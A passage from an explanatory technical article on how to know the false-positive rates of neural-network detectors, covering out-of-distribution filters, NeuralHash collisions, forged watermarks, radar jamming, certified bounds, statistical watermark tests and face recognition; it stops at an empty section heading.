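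Suppose one harmless image in 1,000 shows something unfamiliar, and the gun detector raises an alarm on a fifth of these. That makes 200 false alarms per million images. A filter that rejects 95% of the images causing them leaves 10 false alarms, still ten times a target of one in a million. If the filter accepts 95% of familiar images, a common setting in research, it also rejects about 50,000 ordinary images per million. Having a guard check them all would be impractical, and ignoring them could mean missing about 5% of the weapons the detector would otherwise have caught.

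Such filters usually rely on the network's uncertainty or on how far its internal features are from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measures whether an input is unfamiliar. A network trained on thousands of umbrellas can give an uncertain prediction for a blurred one, while a network never trained on clarinets can confidently label one a rifle because the two look alike. They find that larger models, more data and training on examples of outliers do not remove this error, and that models which estimate the probability of an image have their own fundamental limits.

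A filter for unfamiliar inputs has to be learned from training data that contain only familiar ones, and Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that this is often impossible. For instance, if familiar and unfamiliar sources can produce the same image, no filter can separate them perfectly. A longer version of their work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), concludes that there may be no algorithm that works in every scenario, but also identifies scenarios in which learning is possible.

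Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. They showed that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when these never overlap with familiar ones, because no finite sample is enough to determine exactly where the familiar inputs end. But if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one, a detector can accept only inputs within that distance of a training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it rejects few familiar ones. Detection can also be learned without such a gap if the probability densities are smooth enough.

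Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing filters may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have convenient properties of this kind. That is plausible, but a gun detector's data may not have them. The number of examples needed can be enormous. If familiar images varied in only 20 independent ways, and each example covered a tenth of the range in each, covering all the combinations would take 10²⁰ examples. There is also no guarantee of a gap between a clarinet and the objects in the training images.

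In steganalysis, Lerch-Hostalot and Megías tested a consistency check. They hid an extra message in each image, then used a second classifier trained to tell one hidden message from two. A clean image should then appear to contain one message, and an image that already had one should appear to contain two. They discarded the result if the two classifiers' answers were inconsistent.

The check discarded about half of 5,000 clean BOSS images, and the false-positive rate fell from 25.6% to 13.5% among the rest. It discarded 4,097 of 5,000 clean BOWS2 images, which removed most of the false alarms, but the detector still flagged 720 (80%) of the 903 that passed. The check was more useful as a warning about the whole collection. When half the BOWS2 images contained messages, the error rate predicted from the number of inconsistent answers was 44.3%, close to the true 43.3%, and the calculation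 didn't require knowing which images were clean. When all the images were clean, the same calculation gave 41%, while the true error rate, which in that case is the false-positive rate, was 83%.

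## What happens when someone chooses the inputs on purpose?

A false-positive rate is an average over inputs that nobody chose for their effect on the detector, including the unusual ones described so far. At a rate of one in a million, about 1,000 of every billion photographs still set off a false alarm, and someone who wants a false alarm needs only one of them. If that person sends it repeatedly, the false-positive rate on those inputs is 100%. No test on randomly collected images, however large, can rule this out.

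A low false-positive rate makes a false positive harder to find by chance. If the rate is one in a million, someone who can run the detector on their own photographs has to try a million of them on average, which is not much work for a computer. With neural networks, an attacker can often skip this search and alter a chosen image, sometimes imperceptibly, until the detector responds to it.

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes several reasons to deliberately trigger false alarms in a system that scans private photographs. An attacker could plant altered images on an innocent person's phone to frame them, or spread so many that human reviewers cannot keep up. A government could alter pictures that its critics like to share, then use the alarms to find out who has them. Other attackers may want to discredit the detector. The same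 tactic could work against a detector in a school, where staff who have evacuated three times because of a prank may not react to the fourth alarm.

### Apple's plan to match photographs

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse as users uploaded them to iCloud, its online storage service. The plan relied on a neural network called NeuralHash, which reduces a photograph to 96 bits, its hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture but differ between different pictures. Struppek and colleagues extracted it from a Mac and describe two steps:

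1. A network turns the photograph, shrunk to 360 by 360 pixels, into 128 numbers. Its training pulled the numbers for altered copies of one picture together and pushed those for different pictures apart.
2. Ninety-six fixed planes cut through the space of these numbers. Each bit of the hash records on which side of one plane the photograph lies.

A false positive is a collision, in which a harmless photograph has the same hash as an image in the database.

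Apple (2021) described the plan's safeguards in a security review. The database would contain only hashes that child-safety organizations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied. The phone would compare hashes in encrypted form and could not read the result, and Apple's servers could decrypt the matches only after an account had passed a threshold of about 30. A second, independent hash would then check low-resolution versions of the matching pictures. If it confirmed the matches, a person would review them before Apple closed the account and reported its owner.

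Apple measured the false-positive rate per image by comparing 100 million harmless photographs with the database, and found three false matches. A separate test on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults found none. For its calculations, Apple assumed a worst-case rate of one in a million. The review describes this as a margin of two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate is only 33 times the measured one. The second test was too small to show that the assumption holds for pornography, because by the 3/n rule it excludes only rates above 6 in a million. The nonprofit Open Privacy objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the test photographs showed, and that the hash might not treat all kinds of image alike.

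Apple derived its best-known figure from the assumed rate: a chance of less than one in a trillion of wrongly flagging a given account. The review gives no time period, but Apple's public answers to questions put the figure at one in a trillion "per year". *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, quotes the yearly version. With 1.5 billion users, that rate would mean about one wrongly flagged account every 670 years.

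### Thirty matches in one library

The figure rests on the binomial distribution. If each of N photographs has the same probability p of a false match, independently of the others, then

P(at least 30 matches) = Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−k), summed over k from 30 to N

With p at one in a million, the probability of 30 false matches stays below one in a trillion for any library of up to about 5.8 million photographs. Apple says it assumed a library larger than any that existed. For an ordinary library of 100,000 photographs, the expected number of false matches is 0.1, and the probability of 30 is about 3 × 10⁻⁶³. Even if the rate per image were ten times as high, that probability would be only about 10⁻³³.

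Almost all of this protection depends on the assumption that photographs match independently of one another. People take several pictures of the same scene within seconds, and a perceptual hash is designed to give near-identical pictures the same result. Suppose a library of 100,000 photographs consists entirely of groups of near-identical pictures, either all or none of the pictures in a group match, and the system counts each match separately.

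| Near-identical photographs per group | Groups that must match | Probability of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 × 10⁻⁶³ |
| 5 | 6 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 6 million |
| 30 | 1 | 1 in 300 |

A single group of 30 near-identical pictures in an otherwise varied library raises the probability to one in a million, a million times Apple's ceiling. These are extreme cases, because near-identical pictures do not always share a hash. In a collection of celebrity portraits, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel identified at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, and NeuralHash produced only about a third of the exact matches it should have. The threshold therefore works well for small groups of similar pictures, but less well for long bursts.

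The calculation does not hold against an attacker. Someone who sends a victim 30 pictures, each already checked to match, guarantees that the victim reaches the threshold. The blog Educated Guesswork called Apple's procedure fairly reasonable for chance matches but wrote that it "doesn't work at all for the adversarial case".

### The collisions and Apple's replies

The first collision appeared within about two weeks of the announcement. Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions* reports that a user of the code-sharing site GitHub published what appeared to be NeuralHash, and that hours later someone else produced two clearly different images with the same hash.

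Struppek and colleagues then measured how reliably this could be done, using the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the secret database. They tried to alter 10,000 other photographs so that each matched one of those hashes, and succeeded with 90.81%. The changes were hard to see. Apple measured a rate of 3 in 100 million for harmless photographs matching a listed one, but its photographs had not been altered to match, so both numbers can be correct.

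Apple replied that the published code was a generic version, that the second hash would run on its servers and remain secret, and that people would review every flagged account. The cryptographer Matthew Green expected the final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at Berkeley, thought an attacker could only annoy Apple's reviewers with garbage images until Apple filtered them out.

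Weaver's point is a good answer to the worry that someone could be framed, at least when the planted pictures are plainly innocent. It is weaker if they resemble illegal ones, because reviewers see only low-resolution versions. Like a secret key, the second hash helps because an attacker cannot test images against it. But reviewers can still receive more pictures than they can handle, and each false flag that reaches them exposes someone's private photographs. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues add in *Squint Hard Enough* that providers often ban reported users even when the police conclude the report was a false positive.

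Apple never carried out the plan, so there is no record of its false positives in use. According to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023), the company delayed it in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. Gizmodo's *Apple Officially Cancels Its Plans to Scan iCloud Photo* quotes Apple's statement that children can be protected "without companies combing through personal data". Two victims whose images had circulated on iCloud later sued Apple for not using the available technology. A judge in California dismissed the case in July 2026, ruling that federal law did not require Apple to look for such images, according to The Straits Times' *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud*.

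### Collisions between unaltered photographs

NeuralHash collisions also happen by chance. For Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), Brad Dwyer hashed 1.43 million images from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and found two pairs of different pictures with the same hash (a nail and a ski, and a hatchet and a worm). From this rate of 2 collisions in about a trillion pairs, Dwyer concluded that Apple's measured rate was plausible.

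NeuralHash collides more often on faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 12 collisions among 202,599 celebrity portraits, or about 20 billion pairs, roughly 300 times Dwyer's rate. They found none in an equally large set of images without people. An ideal 96-bit hash would need about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) images to produce a first collision, but the faces produced one after about 70,000. For faces, many of the bits are biased toward 0 or 1 or depend on one another, so the 96 bits work like about 31 independent ones. Similarly, the 2,048 bits in Daugman's iris codes work like about 249. Apple reproduced all of these results and told the researchers that it was looking into solutions. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company has not disclosed.

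Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but this is the share of portraits that collided with another portrait in the set. Apple's rate is the share of photographs that match a fixed database, so the two are not directly comparable. If the database held 20,000 faces similar to these, roughly 12 in a million portraits would match one of them by chance, well above Apple's assumed worst case. The portraits are mostly frontal views, which may make collisions more common than in a family album. A threshold of 30 matches would still make a false flag extremely unlikely if the matches were independent, but they may not be in a library with thousands of pictures of the same child.

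Whether a rate is per comparison or per photograph matters just as much for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's older perceptual hash. Over 150 organizations use PhotoDNA, which involves no neural network. The European Commission has cited a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 50 billion for it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced that figure to a 2019 report by PhotoDNA's co-developer Hany Farid, in which he does not explain how he arrived at it. They found one false match among the portraits at the stricter of two thresholds that earlier research had recommended, and 32 at the looser one. The single match gives a rate of 1 in 20 billion per comparison, which is not far from the advertised figure, though one event is weak evidence. The rate per photograph would be about 1 in 20,000 against a database of a million hashes.

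Prokos and colleagues showed that an attacker can also force matches in PhotoDNA and in PDQ, Facebook's hash, although this is harder than with a purely neural hash. Deliberate collisions don't depend on deep learning, because an attacker can exploit any hash that ignores small changes.

### Forged watermarks

Some companies put invisible watermarks in the images that their AI models generate, and an attacker may try to forge one on a real photograph. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues point out in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) that an attacker could make an obscene photograph look like the output of a company's model and so damage the company's reputation. A forged watermark could also help someone dismiss a real photograph as AI-generated.

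Researchers tested forged watermarks against several watermarking methods. The attacker needed to be able to have an image watermarked, but didn't need to know how the watermark worked. The forgeries made every method worse at separating marked images from unmarked ones, including at thresholds meant to keep false positives rare. RivaGAN held up best, but some forgeries still passed its detector. The experiments do not give a single forgery rate, and they cover only the methods of 2023.

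Many watermark detectors have a false-positive rate calculated from a statistical assumption. A detector might read 64 bits from an image and raise an alarm if at least 51 match the owner's key. If the bits of an unmarked image behave like fair coin tosses, this happens about once in a million images. Xian, Wang and colleagues note in *RAW* that real images may not satisfy this assumption. It fails for a forged image, because the attacker has made the bits match the key.

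### Jamming a radar

Radar has the same weakness, despite its formulas. An enemy with a transmitter can create the same mismatch between the tested cell and its neighbors as a clutter edge does. In the earlier example with 16 neighbors and a design rate of one in a million, interference that makes the tested cell ten times as noisy as its neighbors raises the false-alarm rate to about 13%. A jammer that records the radar's pulse and sends back a delayed copy can be even more effective at causing false alarms, because the matched filter responds to the copy as it would to a real echo.

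If a jammer raises the noise equally in all cells, the constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) property keeps the false-alarm rate at one in a million, but the detector misses more targets. For a target whose echo is 100 times as strong as the original noise, a hundredfold rise in noise cuts the detection rate from 81% to about 0.02%.

A computed false-positive rate therefore isn't guaranteed to hold against an opponent, and neither is a measured one. Radar operators still have a practical advantage, because a jammer has to transmit energy, which the receiver can record and compare with the noise model, whereas an altered photograph may look ordinary to both the software and its user.

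### Certified bounds

Some guarantees do hold against an attacker, provided that the attacker can make only small changes. One technique is randomized smoothing, which Xian and colleagues apply to watermarks. Instead of scoring an image x once, the detector adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x and averages their scores V, which lie between 0 and 1:

S(x) = Φ⁻¹(average of V(x + noise))

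Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. A change of size γ in the image moves S by at most γ/σ, however irregular the network is. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values.

Xian and colleagues use this to limit how often an attacker can hide a watermark. (They call such misses false positives, because their null hypothesis is that the image carries the mark.) With the classes swapped, the same steps limit false alarms:

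1. Calculate S for a calibration set of harmless images and find the threshold t that gives the target rate.
2. Raise an alarm only if S is above t + γ/σ.

An altered harmless image can now trigger an alarm only if the original scored above t. If the originals are exchangeable with the calibration set, the guarantee still holds under any attack of size γ or less.

The certified changes are very small. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who made smoothing practical for large networks in 2019, reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes of size up to 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. Shifting every value by one step on a 256-level brightness scale is a change of size 1.5, and turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.7, so the certificate covers neither. Certification also makes the detector miss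 more real weapons. With σ and γ both at 0.5, the threshold on the average score rises from 0.90 to 0.989, and a real weapon has to score that high under heavy noise.

Another kind of certificate covers unfamiliar inputs. The noise training by Hein and colleagues lowered a network's confidence on the worst nearby image a search could find, but the search might have missed a worse one. In 2020, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein ruled out this possibility by calculating limits on every value inside the network. They start with each pixel's possible range, work out the lowest and highest values each unit in the next layer could have, and continue through to the output. If the upper limit on confidence is below the alarm threshold, no image in that range can cause an alarm. On small color photographs, they allowed each pixel to change by 1% of the brightness range, or about two and a half levels.

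Both certificates cover only images close to a given image. An attacker can bring any object to school or upload any picture, so the result does not have to be within 1% of the given image. A photo of someone holding a clarinet like a rifle, for example, differs greatly from one of an empty corridor. A better proof could not extend the guarantee to every harmless input, because some toys look exactly like rifles.

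## Can a learned detector be built so that its rate is known?

In watermark detection, a deep network can be part of a detector whose false-positive rate is computed. The network turns an image into a short list of bits or numbers, and a classical test flags the image if the list matches a secret key closely enough. Computing the rate then requires the distribution of, for example, 48 bits, which is much easier to model than the distribution of photographs, which nobody can write down.

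### Counting matching bits

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, built a watermark of this kind for an image generator. They trained a network to read 48 bits from any image, then adjusted the last stage of the generator until all its pictures gave the same 48 bits, called the signature. The detector counts how many of the bits read from an image match the signature.

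Suppose that each bit of an unmarked image matches with probability ½, independently of the others. Then

P(at least m matches) = Σ C(48, j) / 2⁴⁸, summed over j from m to 48

Fernandez and colleagues set a target false-positive rate of one in a million. About 87.8 million of the 281 trillion possible strings match the signature in at least 41 places, so a threshold of 41 gives a rate of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, which meets the target. A threshold of 40 would give 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high. If each of 1,000 users has a separate signature, an unmarked image has 1,000 chances to match one, and the threshold must rise to 44 to meet the same target.

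The length of the signature limits how low the rate can go. Several audio watermarks carry only 16 bits, and Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that even a perfect match happens by chance once in about 65,000 tries. With 48 bits, it happens once in 281 trillion. Rezaei, Akbari and colleagues (2024), in *LaWa*, give a rate of 1 in 10¹⁵ for a 48-bit watermark, which is slightly lower than a perfect match allows. They calculated this rate from the same formula, and it is far too low to check by testing.

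The formula is only as good as the assumption of fair, independent bits. Modest departures from it have large effects:

| Bits of an unmarked image | Chance of at least 41 matches |
|---|---|
| Fair and independent | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Independent, but each matches with probability 60% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Fair, but in 24 pairs that always match or fail together | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

Both kinds of departure occurred in practice. Before Fernandez and colleagues corrected their network, its bits were correlated, and one of them was 1 on 95% of unmarked images.

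### Measuring an angle

Reducing the network's outputs to bits discards information about how strong each output was. A second test keeps the M original numbers and treats them as a vector. The key is another vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two. If the vector from an unmarked image is equally likely to point in any direction, then for positive c

P(cosine ≥ c) = ½ [1 − I(c²; ½, (M − 1)/2)]

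where I is the regularized incomplete beta function, which any statistics program can calculate. With M = 3, the formula reduces to (1 − c)/2, the share of a sphere's surface that lies within the given angle of the key. With many dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. For M = 256, a cosine of 0.29 (an angle of 73 degrees) is therefore enough for a false-positive rate of one in a million. For M = 48, it takes a cosine of 0.62 (52 degrees).

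Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, proves a version that counts vectors pointing toward or directly away from the key:

1. To pick a random direction, draw M independent Gaussian numbers G₁ to G_M and divide them by the length of the vector they form.
2. Rotate the axes so that the other vector lies along the first one. The squared cosine is then G₁² / (G₁² + … + G_M²).
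3. This ratio has a known distribution, which gives the formula.

The generalized likelihood ratio test for a constant signal in noise of unknown power has the same form, because its score is n times the squared cosine of the angle between the n readings and a vector of ones. The angle test cancels the length of the network's output, just as the receiver cancels the noise power.

### Biased outputs and whitening

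Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (*Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*, 2025) ran a million unmarked images through the watermark decoders of Stable Signature (without its correction), TrustMark and VideoSeal to check whether real outputs are equally likely to point in any direction. The outputs were strongly biased, strongly correlated or both.

Averaged over ten randomly drawn keys, the false-positive rate still matched the formula closely. A test of the worst case used a key that points in the direction of the decoder's bias. Unmarked images then tended to agree with the key, and the real rate was about 10⁻², whereas the formula gave 10⁻⁶. A vendor might prefer such a key because it makes the watermark look more robust in a benchmark.

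The remedy is whitening, which Fernandez and colleagues had already used for Stable Signature. Gesny and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. Run the decoder on a million unmarked images and record each output vector φ.
2. Calculate the average vector b and the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the spread of each output and its correlations with the others.
3. Factor Σ into LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix.
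4. Replace every later output φ with L⁻¹(φ − b).

After whitening, each output averages zero on those images, and the outputs have the same spread and are uncorrelated with each other. For example, if the second output mostly repeats the first, whitening subtracts the repeated part and magnifies what is left.

After whitening, the measured false-positive rates agreed with the formula for random keys and for the worst case, on two collections of a million images each. Gesny and colleagues note that they could check this only down to about 10⁻⁶. The evidence is thin even at that rate, because a million images should produce about one false positive, and observing exactly one is compatible with any true rate from 0.03 to 5.6 in a million. They compare how well different watermarks are detected at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰, which is supported only by the formula.

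Whitening also corrects only averages and correlations between pairs of outputs, so some rare kind of image could still produce vectors that cluster in one direction. The correction also depends on the images used to calculate it. When Fernandez and colleagues tested their whitened network on computer-generated pictures without a watermark, one bit still had an average value of 0.68. They attribute this to differences between the generated pictures and the ordinary photographs they used for whitening.

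Tree-Ring, another watermark, relies on a different assumption that also failed. It hides a pattern in the random noise an image generator starts from, and its detector runs the generator backward to recover that noise. The formula for its p-value assumes that the noise recovered from an unmarked image is Gaussian. Gesny and colleagues tested 1,300 real photographs and found that the recovered noise was not Gaussian and the p-values were abnormally low. A detector that used these p-values would exceed its stated false-positive rate.

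### Accepting any valid message

The tests so far compare an image with an expected key. Some detectors instead accept any message valid in their code, which is convenient when nobody knows what message an image should contain. TrustMark detectors of this kind raised false alarms on 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues.

This rule would produce false alarms even if the bits were fair and independent. In the tested mode, TrustMark protects a 61-bit message with 35 check bits, and the decoder corrects up to five wrong bits. One string in 2³⁵ is a valid codeword, but 64.6 million strings lie within five errors of each codeword, so a decoder for this code would accept about 0.19% of random strings. The benchmark's false-positive rate was 2.1% to 4.4% per decoding attempt, so chance alone does not explain most of the false alarms.

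Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend testing for the expected message instead. TrustMark transmits 100 bits in total. If the bits decoded from unmarked images are fair and independent, requiring at least 74 of the 100 to match the expected message gives a false-positive rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the same network.

### Randomness in the key

All these calculations treat the image as random and the key as fixed. The more powerful approach is to do the opposite. Take any image, run the network on it and write down the 48 bits. Then choose the signature by tossing 48 fair coins. Each coin matches its bit with probability ½, independently of the others, even if the network's outputs are badly biased and correlated. The number of matches follows the binomial distribution exactly, so for every image x

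P(alarm on x, over random keys) = 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

The image can show a clarinet or the static from a broken camera, or it can be a picture that someone designed to confuse the network. The formula holds as long as nobody used knowledge of the key to choose it. The angle formula becomes exact in the same way if the key is equally likely to point in any direction. (For keys made of plus and minus ones, which learned decoders normally use, the angle formula is only approximate.)

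Gesny and colleagues used this approach to correct Tree-Ring's p-values. They keep the noise recovered from the image fixed and calculate the probability that a randomly drawn pattern would match it as well as the real one does. This probability differs between images, but a numerical method can compute it to any desired accuracy. Gaussian Shading, a related watermark, didn't need this correction because it scrambles the recovered noise with a stream cipher, which produces random-looking bits from a secret key. Its matches therefore behave like fair coin tosses.

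The guarantee applies to the average rate over all keys, but a company normally draws one key and keeps it, and that key may be worse than average. If the average rate is 10⁻⁶, at most one key in 10,000 can have a rate of 10⁻² or higher, since any more would raise the average above 10⁻⁶. This explains why the biased decoders did well with random keys and terribly with the worst one. An operator can reduce the remaining risk by testing a new key on a large set of unmarked images and replacing it if the rate is too high.

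False alarms may also come in clusters. Suppose a platform checks a billion images, and a million of them are copies of the same blank picture. With a random key, the expected number of false alarms is still a billion times the false-positive rate. But either all the copies match or none do, so a key that matches the picture causes a million false alarms at once.

Finally, the guarantee depends on secrecy. If the network is public, someone who runs it on a single marked image can recover most of the signature and forge it on other images. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) see this as a weakness of learned watermarks, whose networks contain nothing secret. Broken-Arrows, an older method without a neural network, also keeps secret how it reduces an image to a vector. Its detector checks 50 secret directions instead of one, so its false-positive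 rate can be up to 50 times the value the angle formula gives for one direction.

### Pseudorandom codes

A fixed signature puts a related pattern into every marked image, and averaging can expose it. Gesny and colleagues averaged the differences between marked and unmarked images and found distinct patterns for Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. An attacker can use such a pattern to remove or copy the watermark.

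Pseudorandom codes, which the cryptographers Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced in 2024, avoid this by giving each image a different string of bits. The strings look random to anyone without the key. The key consists of a random mask, which is as long as the string, and a secret list of r checks. Each check names a few positions in the string. In a valid string, once the mask is removed, the number of ones in those positions is even. Detection works as follows:

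1. The network reads a string of bits from the image.
2. The detector removes the mask by flipping every bit where the mask has a one.
3. It counts how many of the r checks hold.
4. It raises an alarm if the share that hold is above ½ + r^(−1/4).

Now take any string that someone chose without the key. The mask is random, so each check holds with probability ½. If no check follows from the others, the results are also independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, then gives the theorem:

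false-positive rate ≤ e^(−2√r)

With 1,000 checks, the detector raises an alarm if at least about 68% of them hold, and the bound on its false-positive rate is 3 × 10⁻²⁸. Suppose each check covers three positions. If edits or reading errors flip 10% of the bits in a marked image, about 76% of the checks still hold, and the detector almost always finds the watermark. If 20% of the bits are flipped, only about 61% of the checks hold, and the detector usually misses the watermark.

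The proof of the bound requires no assumptions about photographs or the network, and no unproven assumption from cryptography. The claim that the strings look random does require an unproven cryptographic assumption. Gunn, Zhao and Song applied such a code to image generators by using it to set the signs of the starting noise. A network then recovers those signs from the finished picture, with some errors. These errors can make the detector miss a watermark, but the false-positive rate stays within the bound.

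### Randomly drawn detector neurons

A developer can also hide a random key inside a network. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this so that an owner can recognize a stolen network. The method replaces one neuron with a "detector neuron" whose weights form a randomly drawn vector w of length 1, then searches for a trigger image that makes this neuron respond strongly. The owner later runs the trigger through a suspect network. A false positive is an ordinary image that also makes the detector neuron respond above the threshold Δ.

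Let d be the number of inputs to the neuron, μ the average input vector over ordinary images, and V the total variance of its components. For large d, their bound is approximately

P(response > Δ) ≤ V / [d (Δ − ‖μ‖)²]

where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ and Δ has to be larger than it. The probability covers the random draw of the neuron as well as the choice of image. A random direction captures on average only 1/d of the variance, so a strong response is unlikely if there are many dimensions.

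For example, a neuron that covers a 3-by-3 patch of 512 channels has 4,608 inputs. If Δ exceeds ‖μ‖ by half the square root of V, the bound is 4/4,608, or about 1 in 1,150. The angle formula with 4,608 dimensions and a cosine of 0.5 gives a probability below 10⁻²⁸⁰. The bound is much larger because the neuron's response grows with the length of its input, so a few unusually long input vectors could cause false positives. For the same reason, the bound does not hold for every individual image, and it requires knowing the mean and variance of the inputs.

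Sutton and colleagues also bound the false-positive rate of a neuron already in place, using the number of false positives among m samples. This bound is valid but loose. With no false positives in 2,000 samples, it gives an upper limit of 4.3%, while the 3/n rule gives 0.15% at 95% confidence. They drew 50 detector neurons for each layer they tested in image classifiers, and no ordinary image produced a stronger response than the trigger.

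### Training for a constant rate

A radar cannot use a key, because enemy aircraft don't carry watermarks, but its designer can simulate noise. Ordinary training lets a detector's false-positive rate vary with the noise level, and CFARnet, a method by Diskin and colleagues, uses simulated noise to correct this.

In the theory behind it, the goal is to find the classifier that makes the fewest errors among those with a constant false-alarm rate. Diskin and colleagues proved that the generalized likelihood ratio test is that classifier, under conditions like those of their theorem about ideal classifiers. In the example with a constant signal, requiring a constant false-alarm rate removes the term that made the ideal classifier's score grow with the noise power.

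A network cannot meet the requirement exactly, so CFARnet replaces it with a penalty during training:

1. Draw a noise level at random and simulate several inputs with it. Repeat this for many noise levels.
2. Run the network on the inputs without a target and group the scores by noise level.
3. Measure how much the distribution of scores differs from one noise level to another.
4. Add these differences, multiplied by a weight, to the usual classification error, and adjust the network to reduce the total.

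The measure of difference must be computable from samples and change smoothly with the network's parameters. One standard choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is large if scores from the same noise level resemble each other more than they resemble scores from another level. The penalty would be large for the ideal classifier, because a hundredfold rise in noise power raises its scores by about three times their standard deviation at a fixed noise level.

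In the experiments, CFARnet matched the accuracy of the generalized likelihood ratio test where that test works well, and required less computation. Where the test is not optimal, which is common with few readings, CFARnet could outperform it while keeping the false-positive rate nearly constant. CFARnet was also often better in the worst environment. A larger weight on the penalty makes the rate steadier but can reduce accuracy.

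A "nearly constant" rate is a weaker property than the one a radar engineer derives mathematically. Training may not reduce the penalty to zero, and the penalty covers only the noise levels in the simulation. Like the classification error, it is a poor guide to rare false alarms. If training compares 100 samples per noise level, it will usually miss a problem that affects 1 target-free input in 1,000. Diskin and colleagues say the false-positive rates of interest in signal processing are between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, far above one in a million.

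Some nuisance parameters have an exact solution. If the only unknown is the noise power, an engineer can divide the readings by their root mean square before they enter the network. Scaling the noise then leaves the network's input unchanged, so the false-positive rate is the same at every noise level, whatever the network has learned. The engineer can measure that rate by simulating noise at a single level, and a computer can generate the three million samples needed to establish a rate of one in a million. Radar researchers have built detectors that use such inputs. The result still depends on the noise model, and the method requires knowing exactly how the nuisance parameter changes the data.

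### Guns and faces have no planted signal

A gun detector has neither a key nor a noise model, and adding a key would not help. Suppose a school's detector had a secret random key and the same guarantee as a watermark, that any image chosen without knowledge of the key has at most a one-in-a-million chance of setting off an alarm. A student who brings a gun does not know the key either, so the guarantee would also apply to the image of the gun, and the detector would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of catching it.

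Watermarks avoid this problem because the defender uses the key to make the marked images. Only those images depend on the key, so the detection rate can be high while the false-positive rate is low. Guns and faces contain no such added signal. Iris codes come closest to a natural exception, because the fine texture of the iris is largely a product of chance. Faces are less random, since relatives and people of similar age and ancestry tend to look alike.

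CFARnet's penalty does not need a planted signal and could be useful here. Diskin and colleagues point out that a constant false-alarm rate resembles the goal in fairness research of giving different groups of people the same false-positive rate. A developer with labeled photographs from each group could train a face matcher with a similar penalty. This might bring the groups' rates closer together, but the developer would still have to test the matcher to measure those rates, and they could change with a new camera. In a gun detector, the penalty would not help with objects missing from the training data.

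Sometimes a defender can plant a signal in harmless things instead. Software companies sign their programs with a secret key, and a computer can check the signature with a negligible chance of accepting a forgery. A security system can skip signed programs from companies it trusts. But many harmless programs and much malware are unsigned, and a detector without a known false-positive rate still has to tell them apart.

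## What rates have cameras that look for faces and weapons shown in use?

Police forces and schools act every day on alarms from deep networks that look for faces or guns. Face recognition is better documented, because governments have commissioned tests and some police forces publish how many of their alerts were wrong. Much of the public evidence on school gun detectors comes from an investigation into one false alarm.

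### From a face to a score

A face-recognition system compares two photographs in three steps:

1. Find the face in each photograph, crop it and turn it upright.
2. Run a network that reduces each face to a list of numbers, often 512 of them, called a template. As with NeuralHash, training pulls matching templates together and pushes others apart, but here a match means the same person.
3. Treat the two templates as vectors and convert the distance or angle between them into a similarity score. A score above the threshold counts as a match.

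Developers have to measure the false match rate because people who look alike tend to have similar templates. If different people's templates pointed in independent random directions, the angle formula for watermarks would give the rate. With 512 numbers per template, two different people would then reach a cosine of 0.21 in only about one in a million comparisons. Each algorithm also has its own scale, so a threshold of 0.64 on one may be stricter than 0.80 on another.

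If comparisons are independent, a false match rate of one in a million produces at least one false match in 63% of searches of a million faces. The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of its search algorithm. At the same false match rate, each search of the database would return about 19 false matches on average. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, typically with a picture from a security camera, a phone or social media.

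### One threshold, very different rates

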